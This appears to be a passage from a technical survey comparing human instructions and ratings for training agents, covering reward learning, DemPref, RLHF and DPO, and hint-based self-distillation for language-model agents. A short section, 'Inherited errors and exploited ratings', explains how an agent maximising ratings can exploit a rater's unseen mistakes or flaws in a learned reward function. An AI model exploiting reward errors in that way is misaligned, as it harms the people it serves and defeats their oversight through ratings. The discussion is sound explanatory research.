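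The meaning of a teacher's silence depends on which actions she tends to comment on. Bignold and colleagues found that 66% of the ratings in their trial were positive, and concluded that people are more likely to comment on actions they think are correct. The figure alone doesn't prove this, since the car may have been right most of the time. Suppose a teacher comments on 80% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. She is silent after 20% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, so her silence halves the odds that an action was good. If she instead comments on 60% of good actions and 80% of bad ones, her silence doubles the odds that an action was good.

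She may also have looked away or run out of time, in which case her silence is not feedback on the action. Her habits can also change during training. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped giving rewards once the agent appeared to have learned the task. An agent that maximises reward could respond by trying something else.

Telling teachers how the agent will interpret silence doesn't necessarily help. When Cederborg and colleagues told people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the average score on the harder board fell from 413 to 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher.

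### When instructing is hard

In the experiments that favoured instruction, people had only a few actions to choose from. The students had two keys, and the lunar lander had four controls. But a robot arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at every step. Nobody can name the right one in half a second, whereas a rater can still disapprove by pressing a single key.

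A designer can make this easier by letting the person steer the whole arm, but demonstrations still take a lot of work. Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, says that adapting a large general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, most of them given by remote control. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations would take ten hours, and the person giving them has to be skilled at operating the robot.

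Bıyık argues that choosing between two robot movements is often easier than demonstrating the task. But each choice provides little information, so a robot may need impractically many. He sees more promise in the ways people already teach each other, such as doing the task themselves or talking. When his group had people correct a robot in ordinary language, the robot learned their preferences almost twice as fast as with comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one movement at a time.

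Sometimes a person can't give a demonstration. Bıyık's group used comparisons and ratings to adjust the walking pattern of a powered leg exoskeleton. Someone who can't walk unaided could not demonstrate a comfortable way of walking in it, but could say which of two patterns felt better.

People can also give poor instructions when they are free to choose the timing, as in the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded. Bignold and colleagues' instructors were much more accurate, but they had just learned the solution to a task that requires only one simple rule.

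The direct comparisons of instructing and rating share other limits. They used games or simple online tasks, and people taught only briefly, often for about four minutes per agent in Feigh and Krening's second experiment. The samples were small except in Koppol and colleagues' study. Feigh and Krening's participants could also see the whole game and usually knew the best solution. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a follow-up in which teachers saw only part of the game, started from the hypothesis that the earlier findings would not carry over.

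Most of these experiments also assigned people one kind of feedback at a time. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. They could instruct it or evaluate its proposed actions, and 89.5% did both. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people's choices depended on how well the robot had just done, how much progress it had made overall and how much they had come to trust it.

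## Does an agent learn more from instructions or from ratings?

The results of experiments with people depend both on how well people give each kind of feedback and on how much an agent can learn from it. A simulated teacher helps separate the two because it can give every kind of feedback on the same task without getting tired or pressing a key too late. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback using simulated teachers.

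The researchers trained expert programs on each task's true reward function. They recorded 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from various stages of the experts' training, so the recordings ranged from clumsy to skilled. The simulated teacher could calculate a segment's true return, or put an expert in the segment's starting state and record what it did.

| Feedback | What the simulated teacher provided | What the learned reward function had to do |
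|---|---|---|
| Rating | a score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's return | match the score with the segment's total reward |
| Comparison | which of two segments had the higher return | give that segment a higher total |
| Demonstration | an expert's segment from the same starting state | give it a higher total than random behaviour |
| Correction | the expert's segment, paired with the original | give it a higher total than the original |
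| Description | the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | match that average |
| Descriptive preference | which of two clusters had the higher average reward | give that cluster a higher reward |

Training minimises the squared error for ratings and descriptions. The other four kinds of feedback use RLHF's formula for comparisons, and the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the preferred option.

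The designer therefore turns each demonstration into a comparison that the teacher never made, by assuming that the expert's behaviour is better than random behaviour. This assumption is safe but weak. Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert segments here, so they differ only in which behaviour the reward function has to rank below those segments.

A new agent then trained on each learned reward function using reinforcement learning. In six of the ten environments, a simulated body had to run, walk, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm had to sweep an object into place, and the other three were driving tasks.

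Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, but demonstrations were best for the swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the swimmer and a four-legged body called Ant, the agents fell well short of what training on the true reward function could achieve. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF. Comparisons held up relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, although Metz and colleagues warn that their way of reducing it may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

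Trained programs, not people, gave the instructions in this experiment, and the 10,000 segments of 50 steps contain 500,000 actions. The ratings were also unrealistic, because they came straight from the true reward function and so the simulated rater never misjudged anything. The experts did have limits, and the five trained for one walking body had average returns ranging from 3,098 to 5,860. The results show what an agent can do with large amounts of competent instruction and accurate ratings, but not which of the two a person should provide.

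### A poor match that still works

Metz and colleagues also checked how closely each learned reward function matched the true one. For the six simulated bodies, the match was close for most kinds of feedback but poorer for demonstrations and corrections. Yet on the humanoid, poorly matched reward functions trained agents that performed almost as well as the experts, particularly when learned from demonstrations. On Ant, the match was close but the agents were mediocre.

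A reward function can give quite different numbers from the true one and still lead to the same behaviour, as in the kitchen doorway example. The correlation therefore doesn't tell a designer how good the resulting agent will be, and she has to train the agent to find out.

Metz and colleagues then put the predictions of all six reward functions on the same scale and averaged them. In another version, they weighted each prediction by the inverse of its standard deviation, so more certain predictions counted for more. If one model predicts a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10. The combined prediction is 2/12, or 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. This weighting helps only if the models' certainty is justified, since an overconfident model gets too much weight.

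For a simulated running body called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For one of the walking bodies, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In earlier tests with HalfCheetah, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the worst single type in those tests, and adding them made the combinations worse. A designer who combines feedback therefore still has to find out which types to include.

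### What each kind of feedback rules out

Agents' scores don't explain why one kind of feedback helps more than another. One can instead ask which reward functions each piece of feedback rules out.

Suppose the robot's owner can carry a glass to the cupboard in three ways. Going around the rug takes eight steps, crossing its corner takes six steps with one on the rug, and going straight across takes four steps, all on the rug. She assigns each step a penalty of 1 for time, and each step on the rug an extra penalty x, which the robot doesn't know. The routes' total penalties are then 8, 6 + x and 4 + 4x.

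She demonstrates the route over the corner. If she always takes the best route, this one must be at least as good as going around, so x is at most 2, and at least as good as going straight across, so x is at least 2/3. If she had only said that she prefers the corner to going around, the robot would have learned only that x is at most 2.

But repeating the demonstration teaches the robot nothing new, because she will choose the corner every time. Her comparison of the two routes she didn't take would add information. If she prefers going around to going straight across, 8 is less than 4 + 4x, so x is more than 1. The robot needs to know this if a table later blocks the corner. It could also learn this from a second demonstration given with the table in the way.

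Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, work this out in general. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer can convey it with as few lessons as possible. They treat each piece of feedback as one or more constraints of the form

w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

where Φ lists how much of each feature a trajectory contains, with later steps discounted, and w is the list of weights the learner has to find. The fewer weightings that satisfy all the constraints, the more the learner knows.

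In a small grid with two features, the learner received between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of one kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the fewest feature weightings still possible, however many pieces the learner received. Comparisons left far more at first, but almost as few after 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and switch-offs levelled out with many weightings still possible. Repeated switch-offs tend to rule out the same weightings again, because each one concerns only a single trajectory.

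With unlimited feedback, the order changed, and comparisons left the fewest possibilities, followed by corrections, demonstrations and switch-offs. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow the possibilities more than any other kind of feedback, except in special cases where the other kind already implies everything the comparisons would add. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A demonstration implies that one trajectory is at least as good as its alternatives, and unlimited comparisons include every such statement and many others. The result for small budgets is more useful in practice, though it counts a whole demonstration and one answer to a question as equal effort.

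### Choosing where to teach

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, for the reason that the blocked corner illustrates. Their teaching method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), therefore chooses environments as well as feedback:

1. List every distinct constraint that feedback in any of the training environments could provide.
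2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, pick pieces of feedback in the same way.

They tested HSCOT on 50 layouts of a six-by-six grid and 50 layouts of a maze with lava, keeping ten of each for the final test. They ran everything ten times and compared it with a teacher that picked the same number of pieces of feedback at random. The table gives the average number of layouts each teacher used.

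| Feedback | Grid, HSCOT | Grid, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Switch-offs | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Demonstrations needed the fewest layouts in both domains. Switch-offs needed by far the most layouts in the lava maze but fewer than corrections or comparisons in the grid.

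When HSCOT chose the lessons, the kind of feedback made little difference to the final result. In the grid layouts kept for the test, agents taught by HSCOT lost no reward compared with an agent that knew the true reward function, whichever kind of feedback they had. In the lava maze they lost almost none. Agents taught at random lost some reward with every kind of feedback in both domains. Switch-offs were a partial exception to the HSCOT results. In one set of lava layouts that Larian and colleagues mapped individually, the average loss was 0.188 with switch-offs and zero with the other three kinds.

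The content of the feedback also mattered for the random teacher. In the lava maze, random switch-offs worked better than random comparisons. The teacher switched the agent off just before it entered the lava, the most important thing to learn about, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

HSCOT's teacher knows the true reward function and how every training layout works, and it never makes a mistake. No owner could list every constraint that her kitchen offers. A company that plans to collect demonstrations could still use the idea by varying the rooms before asking for more demonstrations in the same room.

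### Demonstrate first, then compare

The rug example suggests combining instructions and ratings by starting with a demonstration and then asking about whatever the demonstration leaves open. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) turns this into an algorithm called DemPref. The robot uses the demonstrations to work out how probable each reward function is, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices. It then asks the person to choose between trajectories, updating the probabilities after each answer and using them to pick the next question.

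Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot getting both kinds of feedback learns at least as much if the demonstrations come first. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. If it asks first, it might ask whether the owner prefers the corner route to going around, and her later demonstration of the corner route would make that answer redundant. Their proof is convincing for a single question but seems less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning later ones, and the best next question isn't always part of the best series.

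The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer, given what the robot knows) − average H(answer, given the true reward)

H is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has 0. The formula favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 divides the range in half, so the car's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. But she can't tell these speeds apart, so her own uncertainty is also about 1 bit, and the information gain, which is the difference between the two, is close to zero. Asking about 22 or 28 divides the range at the same point, but if she could answer that with 90%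 reliability, her uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the gain 0.53. Bıyık and colleagues show that an older method, which used only the robot's uncertainty, could rate a choice between two identical trajectories as highly as any other question.

The robot can also weigh what it expects to learn from each question against a penalty, such as one for the time a person takes to answer, and stop when no question is worth asking. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, the robot stops when it expects to learn less than that from every question it could ask.

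Simulations support combining demonstrations with comparisons. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. The robot learned more about the task from both than from the demonstration alone. But a version of DemPref that represented only two of the task's features got worse as people answered more questions. The answers concerned a third feature, which more questions could not add to the robot's model, so the robot treated them as evidence about the two it had. For example, if the owner chose the quieter of two movements and the robot did not represent noise, it might conclude that she liked slow movements.

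Answering the questions may also be less tiring than giving more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group of twelve who guided a robot by hand rated it at 31.7. There was no evidence that answering the questions took more mental effort.

### When a careless teacher should answer questions instead

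Starting with demonstrations is a poor rule if the person gives bad ones. A robot can instead calculate the expected information gain of every question it could ask and every demonstration it could request, and choose the one with the highest. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies how this choice changes with the rationality coefficient β.

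Suppose a kitchen has twenty cupboards, and the robot knows that glasses belong in one of a particular four. The right cupboard is worth 1 to the owner and the others are worth 0. She can demonstrate by putting a glass in any of the twenty, or the robot can ask her to compare two of the four.

| | Expected gain from a demonstration | Expected gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable owner (β = 5) | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |
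| Careless owner (β = 1) | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |

A reliable owner almost always demonstrates the right cupboard, so the robot can be nearly certain which one it is, while a comparison is often between two wrong ones. A careless owner puts the glass in one of the sixteen irrelevant cupboards 74% of the time, and the robot learns nothing from those demonstrations. A comparison prevents her from choosing any of those sixteen.

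Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds, even when people were equally rational in every kind of feedback. They conclude that the usual rule of asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later isn't reliable enough to follow in general. This is compatible with the argument for DemPref, which concerns the order of feedback that the robot will receive anyway. If the robot's owner is careless, it might do better not to ask for a demonstration.

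The robot needs the value of β to make this choice. Many systems set β to 1, or to the same value for every kind of feedback. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed β was 1 for both chose its questions badly, and those choices caused much of the harm to its learning.

Overestimating β also makes the robot misread the feedback it gets. Suppose the careless owner puts a glass in one of the four candidate cupboards. The robot should now be 48% sure this is the right one, but if it assumes β is 5, it will be 98% sure. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to her choice under the true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that lowers her reward by 1, this probability is at most e⁻¹, or 37%, when the robot assumes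 β = 1, and at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, when it assumes β = 5.

Underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function explains her feedback as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes, so a low guess only keeps the robot unsure for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate. This advice is sensible for interpreting feedback but less clearly right for choosing which type to request, since a robot that underestimates how well someone answers comparisons may ask for a worse type of feedback.

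The researchers estimated β by asking people to pretend they had a particular reward function and measuring how well their feedback fitted it. In a study with seven people, these estimates improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped even more when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. They made little difference for comparisons alone, because people were already nearly perfect at those. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard by giving the controls slippery dynamics, so the study shows that estimating β can matter, but not that people are generally bad at demonstrating.

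Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as those who thought too little about the future, but not with those who were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues' robot also didn't account for how long each kind of feedback takes. DemPref's cost term could account for this, but it would have to vary by task, since people took longer to compare two lunar landings than to fly one.

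### Inherited errors and exploited ratings

Instructions and ratings also fail in different ways. A cloned policy reproduces its teacher's mistakes, and more demonstrations only make the copy more exact. If the owner has never found the fastest way to stack glasses, the robot won't find it either, unless it also has some measure of success, such as a ranking of her attempts.

An agent that learns from a score doesn't have this limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing itself and outperformed an earlier one that began by copying human experts. In an early example with human ratings, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which people can recognise far more easily than demonstrate.

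An agent that learns from ratings can surpass its teacher, but this isn't guaranteed. Metz and colleagues didn't expect their agents to surpass the experts easily, and the agents mostly didn't, even with error-free ratings. All the rated segments came from the experts' own training, so the learned reward function couldn't reliably score anything better. In the method that produced the backflip, people kept comparing the robot's latest attempts, so the ratings could cover better behavior as the robot improved.

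A person's ratings can also be wrong, unlike the result of a Go game. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to put a glass away, and the owner overrates ten of them because she can't see that they chip the rim. A robot that copies her has no particular reason to use those ten. A robot that maximises her ratings will keep whichever way scores highest, and if that is one of the ten, it will chip every glass, even though she overrated only 1% of the ways.

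As with success classifiers, an agent can also exploit mistakes in the learned reward function, even if the rater made none. The 2025 results for Ant may be an example. The learned reward functions agreed closely with the true one on recorded behaviour, yet agents trained on them performed poorly. The agents may have found behaviour unlike the recordings, for which the learned functions gave too much reward, but Metz and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Their simulated rater made no mistakes in the main tests, so those tests can't show how often agents exploit a human rater's mistakes.

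New ratings can correct an exploited reward function if the rater notices what is wrong with the new behaviour. If the owner can't see the chips, rating more attempts won't help. She could instead demonstrate how she holds a glass, which would show the robot a careful way to hold one even though she has never noticed the damage.

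## How are language-model agents instructed?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. A language-model agent also uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. Researchers often treat an agent's whole turn, made up of some reasoning and a tool call, as one action.

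The forms of instruction carry over to text with little change. A user who writes out the answer she wants is giving a demonstration. A user who edits an email the agent drafted is making a correction. "You should have checked the file first" is action advice, although it comes after the agent has acted. A set of tests that a program must pass is a goal.

### Demonstrations, then rankings

Training a model on written answers is behavioural cloning, which people who work on language models call supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same log loss, summed over tokens.

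InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the best-known early example of training a model on demonstrations and then on rankings. The model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. OpenAI then applied RLHF, training the reward function, called a reward model here, on people's rankings of the model's own answers. A ranking of four answers provides six pairwise comparisons to train on.

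A developer could skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so it isn't obvious why a reward model and reinforcement learning should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The answers the language model writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgements either.

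Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this by using the model's own probabilities as scores. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score of answer A is

log(π(A)/π₀(A))

where π₀ is the model before this training. DPO puts these scores into RLHF's formula for comparisons. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the scores differ by log 4, and the formula predicts that people prefer A 80% of the time. Training adjusts the probabilities until such predictions fit the choices people made.

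Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scores and training finds the best solution. In practice, the indirect route, through a reward model, works better. They tested this on summaries of online posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm for both routes. For the indirect route, the language model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on that pair. GPT-4o judged the summaries from the indirect route to be better. Even a model that had finished direct training improved further this way, without new human feedback.

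They then tried to rule out explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, so extra samples don't seem to explain it. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of summaries, so it doesn't depend on giving the reward model more varied data. The argument for DAgger, that a learner needs practice recovering from its own mistakes, doesn't clearly apply because a language model can't normally delete a token after writing it.

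They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, a program only has to check that the route reaches the exit without going through a wall. To find the route, a policy needs the right direction for every cell, or 100 directions in a ten-by-ten maze. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, the comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning can then find the directions through practice, and it only has to search among policies that some simple judge would rate best.

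As this explanation predicts, reward models much smaller than the summarising model picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

Their experiments used comparisons, but they argue that the same reasoning extends to demonstrations. A developer could train a judge on written answers and use it to score the model's own attempts during training. But relabelling the demonstrations as comparisons isn't enough. Swamy and colleagues analyse a method that treats each written answer as preferable to the model's latest attempt, and prove that one version of it makes the same updates on average as plain imitation.

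### Learning from edits

Users of writing assistants correct drafts without being asked, because they need the email or summary themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from these corrections. The program can imitate the edited text, treat it as preferable to the original, or use the amount of editing as a penalty.

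Suppose an agent drafts an email that is too long, too formal and missing a greeting, and the user adds only the greeting. Training the agent to imitate the edited email teaches it to write long, formal emails with greetings. Training it to prefer the edited email to its draft teaches it only that adding the greeting was an improvement, which is correct whatever else is wrong with the email. Imitation should therefore work well when users fix everything, and comparisons should be safer when they don't.

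To test this, the researchers had a language model play two kinds of user. The thorough user edited for every item on a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points", while the partial user edited for only some of them each time. After training on 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, each agent wrote for a thorough user. The table shows how much that user had to change, as a share of the text's length, so lower numbers are better.

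| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained agents | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As expected, imitating a partial editor hardly improved the summaries. With partial editors, comparisons did better than imitation on both tasks. With thorough editors, the results were mixed. Comparisons made the summaries worse than no training, perhaps because agents trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off the repetition, but it may still have affected the scores.

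Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with emails from a partial editor. The last method in the table keeps all the trained agents, tries each on new requests, and increasingly uses whichever agent's output needs the least editing. It avoided the worst failures, though it wasn't the best in any column.

The third approach, which penalises edits, was difficult to implement, so Misra and colleagues analysed it only mathematically. It would treat an unedited draft as perfect, but a real user might send a mediocre email unchanged because fixing it isn't worth the effort.

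### How a model learns from a hint

An agent can't learn by imitation from feedback like "You should have checked the file first", because that isn't what the agent should have written. A person could instead write out the whole turn the agent should have taken, but that is more work.

On-policy distillation is another way to instruct a language model. In its ordinary form, a student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model calculates the probability it would have given each possible token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this gives the student instructions for the states it reaches itself.

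A hint can make the stronger model unnecessary, in a method called self-distillation. The program adds the hint to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the token probabilities for the response the agent has already written. It then trains the model to produce these probabilities without the hint.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a setting, and the agent edits the file without reading it. She replies that it should have checked the file first. At the point where the agent chose its action, the probabilities might be:

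| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | log(with/without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 0.70 | 0.15 | −1.54 |
| read | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| ask | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Writing p for the probabilities without the hint and q for those with it, a common loss is

Σ p log(p/q) = 0.7 × 1.54 − 0.2 × 1.39 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.87

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The program holds q fixed, so training makes "read" more likely and "edit" less likely. A later token that has a probability of 0.98 both with and without the hint adds almost nothing to the loss. The hint therefore mainly affects the tokens it is relevant to, without anyone having to mark them.

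A bad rating would also have made "edit" less likely, but it would have made both "read" and "ask" more likely and applied equally to every token in the turn, including the ones that were fine.

Self-distillation only works if the model behaves better when it can read the hint. A model that ignored or misunderstood the hint would learn nothing useful from it.

The hint can be the user's own words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", gets something else, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The method adds this reply to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the failed answer. The reply then changes the model as well as the rest of the conversation.

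### Ratings, hints or both?

A user's reply can contain both a rating and an instruction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two while people use OpenClaw, an agent that works on the user's computer. After each turn, a judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It rates the turn several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating is used. The judge also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, rewrites it as a short hint. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" produces a rating but no hint.

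The training loss adds the two signals together:

L = w₁ · L_rating + w₂ · L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. L_rating makes every token in a good turn more likely and every token in a bad turn less likely. L_hint compares the probabilities of the model's four most likely tokens at each point with and without the hint.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted marking comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!" None of them mentioned this in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. These are averages over the three users, from five runs:

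| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combination was clearly better than either signal alone. But when each user had a separate model, it was no faster than storing memories about the user for later sessions, which doesn't require training the model. Its lead when the users shared one model may be partly due to more training, since that model learned from all three users' sessions.

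The poor result for hints alone is surprising, because one instruction was worth several ratings in the ten-button example. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, hints are rarer than ratings. If the judge rates 16 turns and finds a useful correction in four, training with hints alone uses only a quarter of the turns. Second, hints stop once the user is satisfied, whereas "thanks" still counts as a positive rating and reinforces what the agent did.

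The other reason is that hints can destabilise training. In the example above, a badly worded hint might cut the probability of "edit" to 0.00001. The logarithm in the last column would then be about −11 instead of −1.54, and this one token could dominate the update. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the value between −1 and 1. They also have the judge write several hints and use the one that least changes the model's list of likely tokens.

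With a larger model, combining hints and ratings took about 12.5 sessions when the program selected hints this way and 16.1 when it picked them at random, which was no better than the 15.8 for ratings alone. No experiment gave the agent equal numbers of hints and ratings, so we don't know how much of the poor result for hints alone is due to hints being rarer.

The test may also have favoured ratings, because a model that sometimes writes more than 100 tokens can learn by trial and error that the teaching assistant likes long comments. Hints should have a bigger advantage when the model would rarely satisfy the preference by chance, as with a particular way of naming files.

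### What should the hint contain?

An agent can generate its own feedback without waiting for a user's complaint. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model read its finished attempt and the outcome, then write a diagnosis of each turn. Their method, HINT, uses these diagnoses as hints.

In a simulated shop where the agent handles returns and exchanges, training on hints alone raised the agent's success rate from 27.2% to 34.9%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the final scores of several attempts, reached 33.2% and needed eight attempts per task instead of one. Hints alone can therefore do at least as well as scores when nearly every turn gets a hint. This supports the view that the rarity of hints was part of the problem in OpenClaw-RL, although the tasks and training losses also differed.

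A more complete hint isn't necessarily better. When the program showed the teacher a successful demonstration of the whole task, the agent's success rate fell to 22.5%, below the untrained agent's rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher seeing later actions in the demonstration and favouring whatever matches them, even if the agent's own attempt has gone differently. For instance, the demonstration might look up a customer by email address when the customer in the agent's conversation has given only a name.

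The agent can also learn from the environment's response without a written diagnosis, but the response often shows where a mistake surfaced, not where it was made. In one attempt, the agent made up a customer's name instead of asking for it, then searched for that name, and the shop's system returned only "user not found". With this message as the hint, most of the training loss fell on the made-up name, as if a different name would have solved the problem, whereas with the diagnosis it fell on the decision to search. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the tool's name received 2.2% of the loss with the raw message and 37.6% with the diagnosis.

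One of the researchers checked 75 of the model's diagnoses and found that 59% were correct, 9% partly correct, and the rest wrong or useless. When the program trained the agent to imitate the corrections that the diagnoses suggested, success reached only 29.1%. Wrong hints probably do less harm in self-distillation because they only shift the teacher's probabilities, and the agent never has to copy them.

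### Where should the hint apply?

In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that most turns in a failed attempt don't need correcting. Their method, which is separate from HINT, has the model read the whole attempt and pick up to three turns that contributed to the failure, and then trains only on those turns.

On a test of calling software functions, the agent's average success rate rose from 25.9% to 41.9%. It reached only 28.3% with OpenClaw-RL's method of judging every turn, and 30.8% when the program applied feedback to the whole attempt. These results compare a new method with its competitors, but another experiment supports the same conclusion more directly. Hints given at the start of a new attempt raised success by 2.7 percentage points compared with no hint, while identical hints given just before the turn where the agent had gone wrong raised it by 8.7.

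*HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for agents that answer questions by searching. A judge model writes one short critique of each failed attempt, and the program shows it to the teacher at every search step. Combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method gave correct answers 39.4% of the time, compared with 35.5% when the hint targeted the earliest critical step.

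The difference may come from the tasks. A search attempt had at most four turns, and all the searches served one question, so a critique such as "look for the director's birthplace, not the film's" is relevant to every search. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, almost a fifth of the mistakes came in the ninth turn or later, and a hint about changing a booking helps little while the agent is still logging in. A hint should probably cover all the turns it is relevant to, and a long task with many different steps has fewer of these.

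### Who should write the hint?

Yeo and colleagues compared several sources of hints. An agent that used the environment's raw responses as hints reached 36.3%, and one that used hints from a fixed copy of the original model reached 37.5%. Hints from a copy that improved along with the agent gave the 41.9% above, and hints from a larger model gave 48.6%. The larger model's hints therefore helped most, but a model can also improve by criticising itself.

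The judge that wrote hints in HindSearch could see the correct answer to each question. Good hints required both the answer and a model capable of using it to explain what had gone wrong. When the judge couldn't see the answer, the agent scored 34.7%, barely above the 33.6% of the best earlier method. With a much smaller judge that could see the answer, the agent scored 34.8%.

If the judge sees the answer, its critique may give the answer away and the agent may memorise it. Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by training on hints only where the agent wrote search queries, not where it gave its final answer. The improvement was also about the same on five sets of questions not used in training.

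Using raw responses from the environment would avoid the need for a writer. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, these responses produced about two thirds of the improvement that the model's own hints did. In the simulated shop, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit, an increase from 27.2% to 30.4%.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, also train the model to predict the same responses. It learns, for example, that searching for a made-up customer will return "user not found". The model reached 38.7% on the shop tasks with both self-distillation and prediction training, compared with 29.4% for self-distillation alone and 20.1% for prediction alone. This is likely because a model that has learned how the shop's system responds is better at working out what an error message implies about its own action. After the model learned to predict responses,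 the teacher's success rate when it could see the response rose from 30.1% to 46.7%.

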